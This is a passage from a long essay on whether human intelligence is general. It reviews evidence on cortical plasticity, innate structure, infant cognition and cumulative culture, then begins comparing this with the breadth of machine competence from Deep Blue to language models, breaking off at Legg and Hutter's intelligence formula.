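In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin of Cambridge and John Krakauer of Johns Hopkins reviewed the best-known studies of this kind and argued that none shows an area of cortex acquiring a wholly new function. Areas receive a wider range of signals than their main function would suggest. When the main signal disappears, the weaker ones become easier to detect, and practice may strengthen them.

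In the 1980s, Michael Merzenich and colleagues found that after a monkey lost a finger, the patch of cortex for that finger began responding to the neighbouring fingers, which seemed to have taken over the unused cortex. But when Tamar Makin's team numbed a finger in human volunteers, they found that its patch already carried information about the other fingers. In 2025, Makin and others reported on three people scanned before an arm was amputated and up to five years afterwards. The brain's map of the missing hand had hardly changed.

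Lotfi Merabet and colleagues blindfolded sighted volunteers for five days while teaching them to read Braille. The volunteers' visual cortex began to respond to touch, then stopped within a day of the blindfold being removed. New long-distance connections could not have grown and disappeared so quickly, so the pathway for touch must have been there already.

This is a convincing argument against the popular idea that the brain can rebuild any part of itself for any purpose. It applies less easily to the ferrets, because the surgeons created a pathway that normal ferrets do not have. The argument also does not show that the cortex consists of dedicated parts. If a sighted person's visual cortex can already use signals from the fingers, it is not purely visual. The hidden abilities that Makin and Krakauer describe are what we would expect if many areas performed similar operations on different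 signals, as Mountcastle thought.

### What changes when people learn to read

Reading is too recent for an area of the brain to have evolved for it. Yet practised readers use much the same small area on the underside of the left hemisphere, whether they read English or Chinese. People with damage to this area may lose the ability to read but still speak and even write.

In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The faster people could read, the more strongly the brain's visual word form area responded to written words. People who had learned as adults also showed this response, so the change does not require learning to read in childhood. In good readers the area responded slightly less to faces, which suggests that letters had competed with faces for space there.

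Dehaene calls this "neuronal recycling". He argues that people learn a new skill by adapting an area that already does something similar, and that this area suits reading because it can distinguish fine shapes and is well connected to the language areas. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues found support for this by scanning children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections at five predicted where each child's word area would later appear.

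Science seems to use older brain systems too. Rea's *How our ancient brains learn new things* describes a study in which nine advanced physics and engineering students thought about 30 concepts, such as gravity and entropy, in a brain scanner. A computer program could identify which concept a student was thinking about from the pattern of brain activity. The researchers traced these patterns to more ordinary abilities. Thinking about waves involved systems that also process rhythms such as a horse's gallop, and thinking about gravity involved systems for picturing a falling apple. This resembles Pinker's idea that people reuse their understanding of space and force to think about abstract subjects.

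Rea also writes that people used the same systems for survival 200,000 years ago. The scans cannot show this, because they were all of present-day students. They also don't show how the students were able to learn the concepts, only how they represent them after training.

Other learned skills depend on areas that serve many purposes. Anna Ivanova and colleagues reported in 2020 that people reading computer code relied mainly on a network in the frontal and parietal lobes that is active in many kinds of demanding tasks, and made little use of the language areas, although code looks like a language. Marie Amalric and Dehaene found in 2016 that professional mathematicians judging statements in fields such as algebra and topology used areas that also respond to simple numbers. These findings do not fit a brain made only of narrowly specialised areas. They do not fit a uniform cortex either,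 because the language areas remained specialised even when a task seemed to suit them.

### Why the same functions appear in the same places

Vision, movement and language usually occupy the same places of the brain in different people. We would expect this if genes had built a separate device for each, but a general learner could produce the same result if its inputs always arrived in the same places. Every ferret, for example, has a visual cortex at the back of its brain because fibres from the eyes normally lead there.

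Faces are a good test, since recognising them matters to any social primate and most people have a particular brain area that responds to them. Michael Arcaro and colleagues at Harvard raised three monkeys without letting them see a face, and the monkeys' carers wore welding masks. The monkeys did not develop the usual face areas, but they did develop areas that responded to hands. In people blind from birth, the usual face area responds when they feel a model of a face. These results suggest that inborn connections determine where a face area can form, but that it needs experience to develop.

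But other areas may not do the job equally well. Martha Farah and colleagues described a boy who suffered brain damage from meningitis when he was one day old. At sixteen he still could not recognise faces, although he was much better at recognising objects. If the cortex were uniform, another area should have taken over face recognition in those sixteen years. Language is more flexible, since children who lose much of the left hemisphere's language area around birth usually develop language in the right hemisphere. But it tends to develop in the mirror image of its usual position, so even this flexibility has limits.

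The timing of experience also matters. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for about three months. When they reopened it, hardly any cells in the visual cortex responded to that eye, and the kittens could barely see with it. Closing an eye in adult cats caused no such loss. Researchers call an early stage when experience has such effects a critical period. Blind people's use of visual cortex for Braille seems to have one too, because magnetic pulses did not disrupt reading in people who had lost their sight after about age 14.

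A general learner can have critical periods, but only if its flexibility follows a timetable that depends partly on genes. Critical periods are another reason the thought experiment about Stone Age people uses infants and not adults.

### What a small genome can specify

If genes did build dedicated devices, the instructions would have to fit in the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculated how much the genome can hold. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> nerve cells with more than a thousand connections each, or at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections in all. Naming the cell at the far end of a connection takes about 37 bits, because 2<sup>37</sup> is a little over 10<sup>11</sup>.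 A full list of connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

The worm *C. elegans* is small enough to avoid this problem. It has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections, which would take about 7 kilobytes to list by the same method. Worms with the same genes have nearly the same wiring. In larger animals, the genome can contain only rules for growing the connections. A short rule can produce an enormous structure. For example, the instruction to connect every cell to its four nearest neighbours would wire a grid of any size.

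Zador concludes that evolution has encoded much inborn structure in such rules, and that most animal behaviour depends more on this structure than on learning. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of the other species still digs burrows like those of its biological parents. In other cases, inborn structure provides a framework for learning. When young rats first leave the nest, some of their brain cells immediately begin to respond to particular places, forming a map of their surroundings. The rats are born with the tendency to form this map but have to learn which places go on it.

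Zador's examples show that a genome can specify complex behaviour, but most involve animals with little time to learn. He himself calls people an outlier because we stay immature for so long. His calculation rules out a complete list of connections in the genome, which hardly anybody believed in, but leaves open how much of the human mind is inborn. Even 1 per cent of the genome could hold more text than the complete works of Shakespeare, which is plenty of room for specialised mechanisms.

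### Cannell's universal learning machine

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay for the online forum LessWrong, Cannell (2015) started from the same limit and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. If the genome has little room, he reasoned, evolution should favour a compact learning procedure over many separate devices. He described a machine with three inborn parts: an initial preference for some models of the world over others, a measure of success, and a procedure for learning. In his account, everything else in the mind comes from experience, apart from a rough layout and a few simple circuits.

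Cannell contrasts this with Cosmides and Tooby's view that the mind is made up of many specialised mechanisms. He cites the rewired ferrets, the blind people who use echoes, and the success of artificial neural networks that start with almost no knowledge. He concedes that the specialised view seems to be strongly supported by the fact that each function is found in much the same place in different people's brains, though this could be largely because inputs reach the brain in the same places.

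A harder problem is that the theory is difficult to refute. Cannell argues that failing to learn something in practice would not show that a brain lacks universality, just as an old processor is still a general-purpose computer even if it is too slow to finish a calculation. This is true, but it means that almost no human failure could count against the theory. A child who never learns to recognise faces might have needed more time. Neural networks show what a simple learner can do, but not that brains work the same way. Critical periods and the boy who could not recognise faces are evidence against the idea that, within one lifetime, any part of the cortex can learn a task as well as any other.

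### Byrnes's learner and its steering system

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks both sides are wrong to treat the brain as a single thing. His essay *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, divides it in two. He argues that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, "learns from scratch". Like a neural network with random settings, this part is no better than chance at helping the animal until it has learned something. The rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, contains inborn circuits that work from birth.

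A cortex that learns from scratch would still have an inborn learning procedure, inborn large-scale wiring and inborn settings, such as how fast each area learns and at what age, so it need not be a blank slate. Byrnes believes the whole cortex uses roughly one procedure, but his definition of learning from scratch would allow a different procedure in each of 50,000 areas.

The inborn circuits guide the learning. In *Two subsystems*, another essay in the same series, Byrnes calls them the Steering Subsystem and suggests that they reward a human for gaining status and a squirrel for burying nuts. A similar cortex could then learn very different things in the two species. Byrnes in effect proposes where in the brain to find the inborn measures of success that Chiappe and MacDonald had described. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* is an admiring account of Byrnes's theory by a researcher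 who had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many such measures to train different parts of the cortex.

The theory also explains why the brain processes each sense twice. Mice run away from a dark shape that expands overhead, which may be a hawk. Cells in a mouse's visual cortex may learn to respond to such shapes, but the genes cannot specify in advance which cells will, so they cannot connect those cells to an escape circuit. The brainstem therefore needs a simple visual system of its own, with fixed connections to the escape circuit.

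Byrnes finds further support in the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion tiny cells that mix incoming signals. The genome has too little room to specify each connection, so he thinks that nearby cells connect at random. If so, the rest of the cerebellum must learn which mixtures are useful. In fruit flies with identical genes, comparable cells do connect differently, but he is unsure whether this is true of vertebrates.

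His theory predicts that anything useful newborns do without having learned it comes from the brainstem and nearby structures, not from the cortex. Some babies are born with fluid in place of nearly all their cortex, and in the first weeks many of them suck, cry and move much as other babies do. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes control only gradually, over the first year and beyond. Newborns prefer to look at patterns that resemble faces, but researchers have long suspected that this preference too depends on circuits below the cortex.

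### What infants expect

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks infants are born with more knowledge than this. In her view, they begin life with several systems of "core knowledge", each for a single subject, such as objects, number, places or agents (beings that act for a purpose). She thinks other animals share many of these systems, and that people go further partly by using language to combine knowledge from different systems. If she is right, a mind could become general by connecting specialised parts, much as Robin Hanson suggested.

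Babies cannot explain what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. They then put a box in its path. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and sometimes it appeared to pass through it. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, although they had already seen that movement many times. The researchers concluded that infants of this age know that a hidden object still exists and that a solid thing cannot pass through it.

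Karen Wynn used a similar method to study number in 1992. Five-month-olds watched a hand place a doll on a stage. A screen then hid the doll, and the hand placed a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two. To study how infants understand agents, Amanda Woodward showed them a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. Infants as young as five or six months looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached in a new direction for the old one, as if they had expected the person to want the same thing.

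Longer looking can have several causes. Susan Rivera and colleagues argued in 1999 that infants may prefer a screen that moves further. Other laboratories have had mixed results with Wynn's experiment. In a well-known 2007 study of how infants judge agents, Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that 26 of 28 infants chose a puppet that had helped another up a hill over one that had pushed it down. When 37 laboratories repeated the test together, using data from 567 infants, 49 per cent of those who watched the helping scene chose the helper, no better than chance. This shows how misleading a striking result from a small group of infants can be, though it does not refute Spelke's claims about objects or number.

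Byrnes points to another long dispute, over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. Newborns do stick out their tongues in response, but they also do it at flashing lights and bursts of music. He argues that even when a finding is sound, researchers must rule out early learning and identify the part of the brain responsible. By three months, an infant has been awake for about 4 million seconds. The drawbridge experiment cannot show that knowledge of objects is inborn, because five-month-olds have had even longer to watch things.

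Newborns are a better test. In 2009 Véronique Izard and colleagues played strings of syllables to babies a few days old, then showed them pictures with various numbers of objects. The babies looked longer when the number of objects matched the number of syllables, as long as the alternatives were far apart, such as 4 and 12. Only a few dozen babies took part. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara tested newly hatched chicks that had never seen one object hide another. The chicks searched for a missing object behind a screen large enough to conceal it rather than one that was too small.

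The chicks are good evidence that an animal can have useful expectations about objects without learning them from objects. This makes Spelke's view of human infants more plausible, although human infants might learn what chicks know at hatching. Byrnes can accept inborn expectations if they come from outside the learning parts of the brain. But nobody has shown that the brainstem can reason about hidden objects or match numbers across the senses. If the cortex turned out to do these things without prior learning, his theory would be wrong about the cortex.

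The theory may be hard to test in practice, because Byrnes also allows for learning in the womb. Wiesel and Hubel found in 1974 that monkeys without visual experience already had an orderly arrangement of cells that respond to lines at different angles. Byrnes could attribute this to inborn wiring that is not yet useful to the animal, or to spontaneous activity in the developing visual system before birth. He says he is confident mostly because he has been able to explain many facts by assuming he is right. That is weaker support than a successful prediction, since a theory that allows so much variation in wiring and learning rules can fit many facts.

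His division still explains the findings better than the idea of a uniform learner or of a collection of dedicated devices. It allows for a face area that needs both suitable connections and the sight of faces, and for a ferret that can see with its auditory cortex. It is also compatible with human generality, because inborn circuits can direct an infant's attention to voices, faces and other people's actions without determining what the infant learns from them.

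Byrnes goes further and cites quantum mechanics as a sign that the learning procedure must rest on simple, general principles, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. He cannot see how a mass of special-purpose machinery could have produced a theory so remote from ancestral life. Simple principles do seem the more likely explanation, but specialised systems combined through language, as Spelke proposes, might also explain it, and the physicists who devised the theory could draw on several centuries of mathematics.

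## How much of human ability lies in learning from others

Ice Age hunters relied on their elders' knowledge of animals and plants, much as physicists rely on earlier mathematics. Some anthropologists think that most of what looks like one person's general intelligence is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that many people have built up over generations, beyond what any one of them could invent alone.

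### Franklin's men and the Netsilik

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, left Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage. He had a hand-picked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and when food ran short the crew set off on foot. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet Inuit have raised children in the region for at least 700 years, according to Boyd's *Culture*. The Netsilik, the Inuit of the island, call its main harbour Uqsuqtuuq, or "lots of fat".

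In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue from such disasters that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. To survive a winter on King William Island, people need caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewn with sinew thread. There is no wood to burn, so they need soapstone lamps fuelled with seal fat. To get the fat, they must find a seal's breathing hole in the ice and wait beside it, sometimes for hours, with a harpoon whose detachable head is tied to a line. Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Netsilik, but they did not learn these things in two years in the ice. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the island from 1903, asked the Netsilik to teach him, and he and his crew survived.

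The comparison is a little unfair to Franklin's crew. About 105 men left the ships together, many of them already ill, in a region that supported only small, scattered camps. Even expert hunters might not have been able to feed so many people in one place.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are better evidence, because they had lived in the Arctic all their lives. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but did not know how to make them. For about 40 years they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, which suggests that they had needed the tools all along but had been unable to reinvent them.

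Boyd and his co-authors use this argument against the cognitive niche, the theory that people spread across the world by using reason to solve each new problem. They accept that people reason better than apes, but think this matters less than how well people learn from one another. People often use a technique without understanding why it works. In Fiji, for example, pregnant women avoid eating certain sea creatures that can contain dangerous toxins. The women share these taboos but give different reasons for them.

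### When copying pays

Evolutionary models show that copying does not help a species if all it does is save individuals the trouble of finding things out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good hunting technique yields 10 units of food and working it out uses up 4, so people who work it out for themselves gain 6. Copiers gain the full 10 if the technique still works, but nothing if the herds have moved and it is out of date. While copiers are rare, they do better than everyone else, so they become more common. But then they increasingly copy other copiers, and more of what they copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading when a copied technique works only 60 per cent of the time. Copiers then gain 6 on average, the same as everyone else, so the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

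According to Boyd and colleagues, copying makes people better off on average only if it also improves the techniques available to copy. This can happen if people work things out themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard, if they start from the last generation's best design, or if they choose successful people to copy.

They illustrate this with the kayak keel. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters' kayaks veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter, Jens Reimer, fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak in imitation of a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made such bad copies that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. They found that the plates worked there, and over the next 50 years other hunters improved the design. The story also partly supports the rival theory, since Reimer had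 understood the problem and reasoned from ships to kayaks, but luck and copying contributed at least as much to the keel as his reasoning did.

### Children and apes on one set of tests

If people depend on learning from others, young children might be unusually good at it before they are much better than apes at anything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. Ten tasks were about space, quantities and causes, and six were about other individuals.

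| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Use a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Find a hidden reward by its sound | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Copy a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Use another's cue to find a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Gesture to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

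The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and about twice as well on the social ones. If people were simply better at everything, the children should have been ahead on both. The researchers concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning and communicating, and that children use these to learn other skills from the people around them.

Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the task scores did not reveal a general factor, and take this as further evidence against explaining human minds by "more cerebral horsepower". This argument is weaker, because a species could improve at everything without its members' scores becoming more closely correlated.

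Frans de Waal and three colleagues questioned in 2008 whether the test was fair, because the children had a parent with them and were tested by their own species, while the apes were tested by another. Herrmann's team had anticipated part of this objection. In earlier studies with the same social tasks, apes had done no better with a partner of their own species. Apes that were bolder with new people and objects also did not score higher on the social tasks.

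The scoring may also have exaggerated the contrast. Participants could succeed by guessing on nine of the ten physical tasks but only two of the six social ones. In a choice between two cups, an animal that knows the answer 36 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses will be right 68 per cent of the time. Guessing therefore narrows any gap between species on the physical tasks. A third of the social average also comes from three trials of the copying task. Without them the children would average about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees about 49, a gap of 20 points instead of 38.

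The children also beat the apes on the three tasks that involved judging causes before acting, such as the one with the sound. Herrmann and colleagues therefore raise another possibility, that people are unusually good at working out hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to a general ability than to a special social skill. The test also can't show how much of the children's advantage was inborn, since they had been using language for about a year and watching adults for longer.

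### Building on other people's solutions

Cumulative culture requires people to build on what they have copied, so copying one solution is not enough. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave a three-stage puzzle box to groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees, and children aged three and four. Each stage depended on the one before and released a better reward.

Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage in 30 hours, and no monkey reached it in 53. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children told one another what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won. Children who received more of this help usually got further. The team did not see the chimpanzees or monkeys teach or share in this way.

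The experiment does not show which kind of help mattered most, because the researchers did not decide who received it. The children could also talk, and they were probably used to boxes with buttons and dials. But the chimpanzees had twelve times as long as the children, and one chimpanzee found the full solution, but the others did not learn it from that chimpanzee.

Children sometimes copy more than they need to. If an adult makes some pointless movements while opening a box, children usually repeat them all, but chimpanzees tend to skip them. Copying everything can be useful, because a learner who drops every step that seems pointless may ruin a technique that works for reasons nobody can explain. For example, a cook who does not know that a root is poisonous might see no reason to soak it for days.

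### How a population could lose a skill

A group can also lose its stored knowledge, as the Polar Inuit did. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) proposed that this can happen even without an epidemic if too few people learn from one another.

In his model, everyone in each generation tries to learn a skill, such as making fishing nets, from the best maker in the population. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied. A few end up better through luck or experiment, and the best of these becomes the one whom the next generation copies. A larger population makes more attempts, so its best copy is likely to be better. The average change in skill per generation is:

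Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and *β* is how much copies vary. Variation helps because if everyone makes the same mistake, nobody improves on the original. The constant 0.577 comes from the curve Henrich chose for copying errors. The skill improves only if *N* is larger than e<sup>*α*/*β* − 0.577</sup>, and decays below that threshold.

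Suppose rising seas reduce a population from 4,000 learners to 800. The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of *β*, for two skills that differ slightly in how hard they are to copy.

| Skill | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (*α*/*β* = 7) | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| Harder (*α*/*β* = 8) | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |

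The smaller population keeps improving at the easier skill, though more slowly, and gradually loses the harder one. An inventive person may rediscover the harder skill, but it will decay again because too few people can copy it well. Henrich assumed that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so his model cannot be evidence that they do, but it shows how people with equal minds could end up with very different tools.

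### Tasmania

Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers.

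Tasmanians had once used at least a few more tools than this. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools meanwhile became somewhat finer. Fish bones also vanished from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later described people who were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. The archaeologist Rhys Jones had estimated that about 4,000 Tasmanians lived there when Europeans arrived. From that number, Henrich left out children and the elderly, and counted only one sex because men and women learned different crafts, which gave about 800 learners for each skill.

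Henrich argues that the Tasmanians could have used the missing tools. He compares them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder place and hunted similar animals. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes, and they also had contact with larger populations to the north.

The evidence that Tasmanians lost complicated skills is thin. One archaeologist has suggested that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case people may never have fished there. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that bone points are the only objects the Tasmanians are known to have given up. People make a bone point by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After they stopped making them, the Tasmanians still wove baskets,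 built waterproof shelters and made necklaces of pierced shells, all of which seem harder. They also had many songs, dances and stories. Henrich calls Tasmanian boats crude, but his critics call them seaworthy.

If the critics are right about the bone points, the Tasmanians gave up an easy skill and kept harder ones, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Bone tools may have had other uses that were harder to learn, such as sewing warm clothes, but this is a guess, because no trace of such uses survives.

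### Population size elsewhere

In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas applied a similar model to the late rise in symbolic objects. In their version, children first learn from a parent and may then learn from someone more skilled. The team used genetic data to estimate when other regions became as densely populated as Europe was at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, and compared those dates with when art and complex tools appeared. The match was fairly good in some regions and poor in others. Vaesen's team points out that, according to newer genetic estimates, Africa's population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when complex behaviour was supposedly appearing there, and Europe's was at a low point when art began there.

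Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found better support for a link between population size and tool complexity in 2010. They compared ten island peoples in Oceania who fished and farmed, and those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tool and more complicated ones. Islands suit this test because the sea limits contact, but ten is a small sample. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Only the Oceania study and a study of 45 food-producing societies found the predicted link. Four of the other six found that tools were more complex only where the food supply was riskier.

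Vaesen's team also objected that few people learn from the best expert in the whole population. In many small societies children learn mostly from their parents, and in the team's simulations population size has no effect if people learn only from their parents. Henrich had considered the case where people copy their parents nine times in ten and the best expert once. Skills then change at a tenth of the speed, but the threshold stays the same.

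Henrich, Boyd, Powell, Kline and others replied later in 2016. They argued that models with other kinds of copying give the same result, and that the relevant population is everyone who learns from one another, which may be far larger than a single group. They also cited laboratory experiments. In one, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and larger groups were better at keeping and improving the designs. The critics were not persuaded and responded in *The Tasmanian effect and other red herrings*.

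The reply is right that contact matters more than the size of a band, since foragers often visit and marry over long distances. But this makes the theory harder to test for the Stone Age, because nobody can count the visits between bands. The experiments show that group size can matter, but they don't show that it explains any particular change in prehistory.

Which side is right matters less for deciding whether Stone Age people had the same inborn capacities as people today. The critics suggest that risk, crowding or specialised crafts may explain changes in tools, and none of these requires a difference in ability. Both sides therefore give reasons not to infer from simple tools that their makers had simple minds.

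### Heyes's cognitive gadgets

The argument so far has been that people learn their knowledge from others but are born with the means of learning it. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that people also learn some of their ways of thinking from others. Her clearest example is reading, which depends on a specialised area of the brain and feels automatic, but which everyone who can read learned from other people. Heyes thinks that people acquire imitation, language and mind-reading (working out what other people think and want) in the same way.

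On her account, human infants are born with a starter kit that differs from a chimpanzee's mainly in degree. They are more sociable, pay more attention to faces and voices, and have more powerful general mechanisms for learning and memory. The gadgets develop when a child with this kit grows up among people who already have them.

To imitate a facial expression, a child has to connect the sight of someone else's face with the feeling of moving their own, which seems unlikely to be learned. Heyes suggests that children do learn the connection, when adults imitate them, when they look in mirrors and when they move in time with others. If so, training should be able to change it. When people watch someone move an index finger, the muscles of their own index finger normally become slightly more active. In 2007 Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes trained volunteers to move their little finger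 whenever they saw an index finger move. Afterwards, seeing an index finger move activated the muscles of their little finger instead. This shows that experience can alter the connection, but it does not show that children learn it, because training could also alter an inborn connection.

Some of the evidence on mind-reading comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first children to use it had few signs for thinking or believing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested them as adults by asking them to predict where someone with a mistaken belief would look for an object. These older signers did worse than younger ones, who had learned a richer version of the language. Two years later, after the older signers had picked up more signs for mental states, they did better.

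This is strong evidence that conversation helps people to reason about beliefs, but weaker evidence that the whole ability is a cultural product. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tracked apes' eyes while the apes watched films in which a person was mistaken about where something was. The apes tended to look where the person would wrongly expect to find it. If they were following the person's belief, part of mind-reading is older than language. Heyes interprets such looking as a response to simpler features of the scene.

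Her account also explains the results from children and apes differently. Herrmann's team treated copying as an evolved human skill, while Heyes would say that the children had already had two and a half years to learn it. One way to test these explanations is to give young apes a human upbringing. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki as if she were their child. She learned to imitate some actions on request, which suggests that upbringing matters, but after years of training she could say only about four words. This was a harsh test, because an ape's vocal tract is poorly suited to speech. Still, no ape raised by people has acquired language or arithmetic as an ordinary child does, so the human starter kit must be very different from a chimpanzee's, whatever culture adds to it.

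### The same kit but different minds

If Heyes is even partly right, two populations could have the same inborn mental traits and grow up to think differently. The Pirahã, who have no number words, cannot keep exact track of eight objects, and a people who seldom talked about beliefs might be slower to work out what others believe. A child born to city parents but raised in either group might well have the same difficulty. Bender, Straffon and colleagues (2023), in *The Dual Role of Culture for Reconstructing Early Sapiens Cognition*, conclude that Stone Age groups probably differed in how they thought. They suggest comparing many living peoples to find out which abilities are universal, and so more likely to be old.

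The inborn abilities people start with need not have stayed exactly the same, because culture can change which genes are useful. In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, Richerson and Boyd (2020) argue that dependence on culture gave people a longer childhood, with more time to learn. If culture changed inborn traits in the distant past, it could have kept doing so after 40,000 years ago, and their theory gives no reason to expect that it stopped.

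The claim that human intelligence is general holds, but in a narrower form. An infant can apparently learn the skills of any human society from people who have them, and adults can do a good deal of this too, as Amundsen's crew did. This learning is general-purpose because seal hunting, laboratory work and algebra have little in common, and the learner's ancestors need not have practised any of them. But people cannot always work out the skills they need from scratch, since the Polar Inuit could not reinvent a kayak they remembered.

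Copying can't account for everything either, because someone had to find each improvement before others could copy it. Reimer saw that a rudder might steady a kayak enough to aim a gun from it, which no earlier hunter had needed to do. Individuals may add little in each generation, but they must be able to add something in every field where culture accumulates, from boat-building to mathematics.

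## How broad machine competence is now

Language models learn from the knowledge that people have accumulated over generations and written down. Most earlier AI programs did not, and each could do only one job.

### What "narrow" used to mean

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined up to 200 million positions a second and rated them with a formula that its engineers had designed for chess with advice from grandmasters. It could not play draughts. Like Descartes's clock, it was better than any person at one task and useless at others, because people had built in by hand only what it needed for that task.

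Later programs learned for themselves but were still narrow. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, described a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. In 29 of them it reached at least three-quarters of a professional games tester's score. The team used the same design and learning procedure for every game but trained a new network from scratch each time, so the network that played Breakout could not play Pong. Even within one game, a small change could make a program play badly. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues trained a similar program on Breakout, and its score fell sharply when they moved the paddle slightly up the screen.

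DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its learning procedure was fairly general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game.

### One network for many fields

A language model is a neural network that learns by adjusting its settings to predict the next piece of a text. Good predictions depend on knowledge of the subject, such as cooking for a recipe or mathematics for a proof. The network uses the same settings for every text, so training on a large enough collection produces one network that can handle many subjects.

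OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion of these settings. Given a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, it would usually supply the French, although nobody had trained it specifically to translate. Developers have since trained such models further, using people's ratings of their answers and automatic checks on their mathematics and programming, and have added pictures and sound. ChatGPT, the first of these systems that the public could easily use, wrote poems and rap lyrics, did students' homework and produced convincing reviews of scientific papers, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

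This breadth comes largely from the breadth of human writing. The competence is still real, since people also get most of their skills from others. But people can learn unwritten skills through demonstration and practice, such as how to recognise one antelope's tracks on hard ground. A model's training text doesn't cover such skills unless somebody records them.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

To measure breadth, researchers have to decide which tasks count. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which a researcher can set and mark, from abilities, which the researcher has to infer from performance on tasks. On this view, general intelligence is the ability that covers all cognitive tasks. In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that includes every task a computer could set:

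Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

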